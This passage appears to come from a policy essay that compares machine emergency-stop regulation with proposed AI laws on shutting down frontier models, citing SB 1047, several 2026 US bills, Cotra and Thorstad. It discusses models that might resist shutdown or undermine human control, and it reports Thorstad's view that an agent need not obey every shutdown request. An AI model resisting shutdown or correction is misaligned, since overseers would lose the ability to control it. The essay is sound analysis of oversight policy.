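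California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required more. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed to be able to fully shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for using the shutdown and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance with the bill. The audit resembles OSHA's yearly validation, and the bill likewise didn't specify how well the shutdown had to work.

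Both texts mainly concern the first claim. A developer could satisfy either text with a good external stop and no evidence about the model's willingness.

The US bills of late 2026 focus on whether a model may be released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three proposals in Congress, none of them law. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, making it the closest of the three to type examination. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

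Proposed AI laws differ from the machinery rules, and from one another, in who has to prove what. A press maker had to show that a control was safe before using it. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic circulated a draft bill, a variation on the FRONTIER Act, and Nathan Calvin objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a system. Under such a law, missing evidence about whether a system could be stopped would count in the developer's favour.

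### Whether to borrow the machinery bar

In a passage that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that each leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, an arrangement modeled on the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Examining training corresponds to what German test houses did when they began examining a controller during its development.

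Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra expects the industry to need shared technical standards, enforced on every company, but she first wants far more concrete evidence, published so that outside scientists can judge it.

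Her objection applies fully to the second claim. An assessor who certified today that a model would not resist shutdown would be vouching for something nobody knows how to establish, as OSHA's missing validators would have been. The history of machine controls only partly supports her, because German examiners approved microprocessors before there was an international standard. But those examiners could insert faults and observe the results, and no equivalent test exists yet for a model's motives.

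Thorstad objects that technical methods for making agents accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax" by reducing how well the models perform, and argues that developers should know how widespread resistance to shutdown is before accepting that loss. He also thinks the important case is shutdown when carrying on would lead to catastrophe, since an agent need not obey every request. The emergency stop standard, by contrast, allows no exceptions, because a person who sees danger has no time to argue about whether it is serious enough.

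An external stop can leave the model performing as well as before, though the developer has to pay for a second shutdown path, regular drills and someone to keep watch. Publishing the drill results would also do little to help competitors build better models, so the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence would hardly apply.
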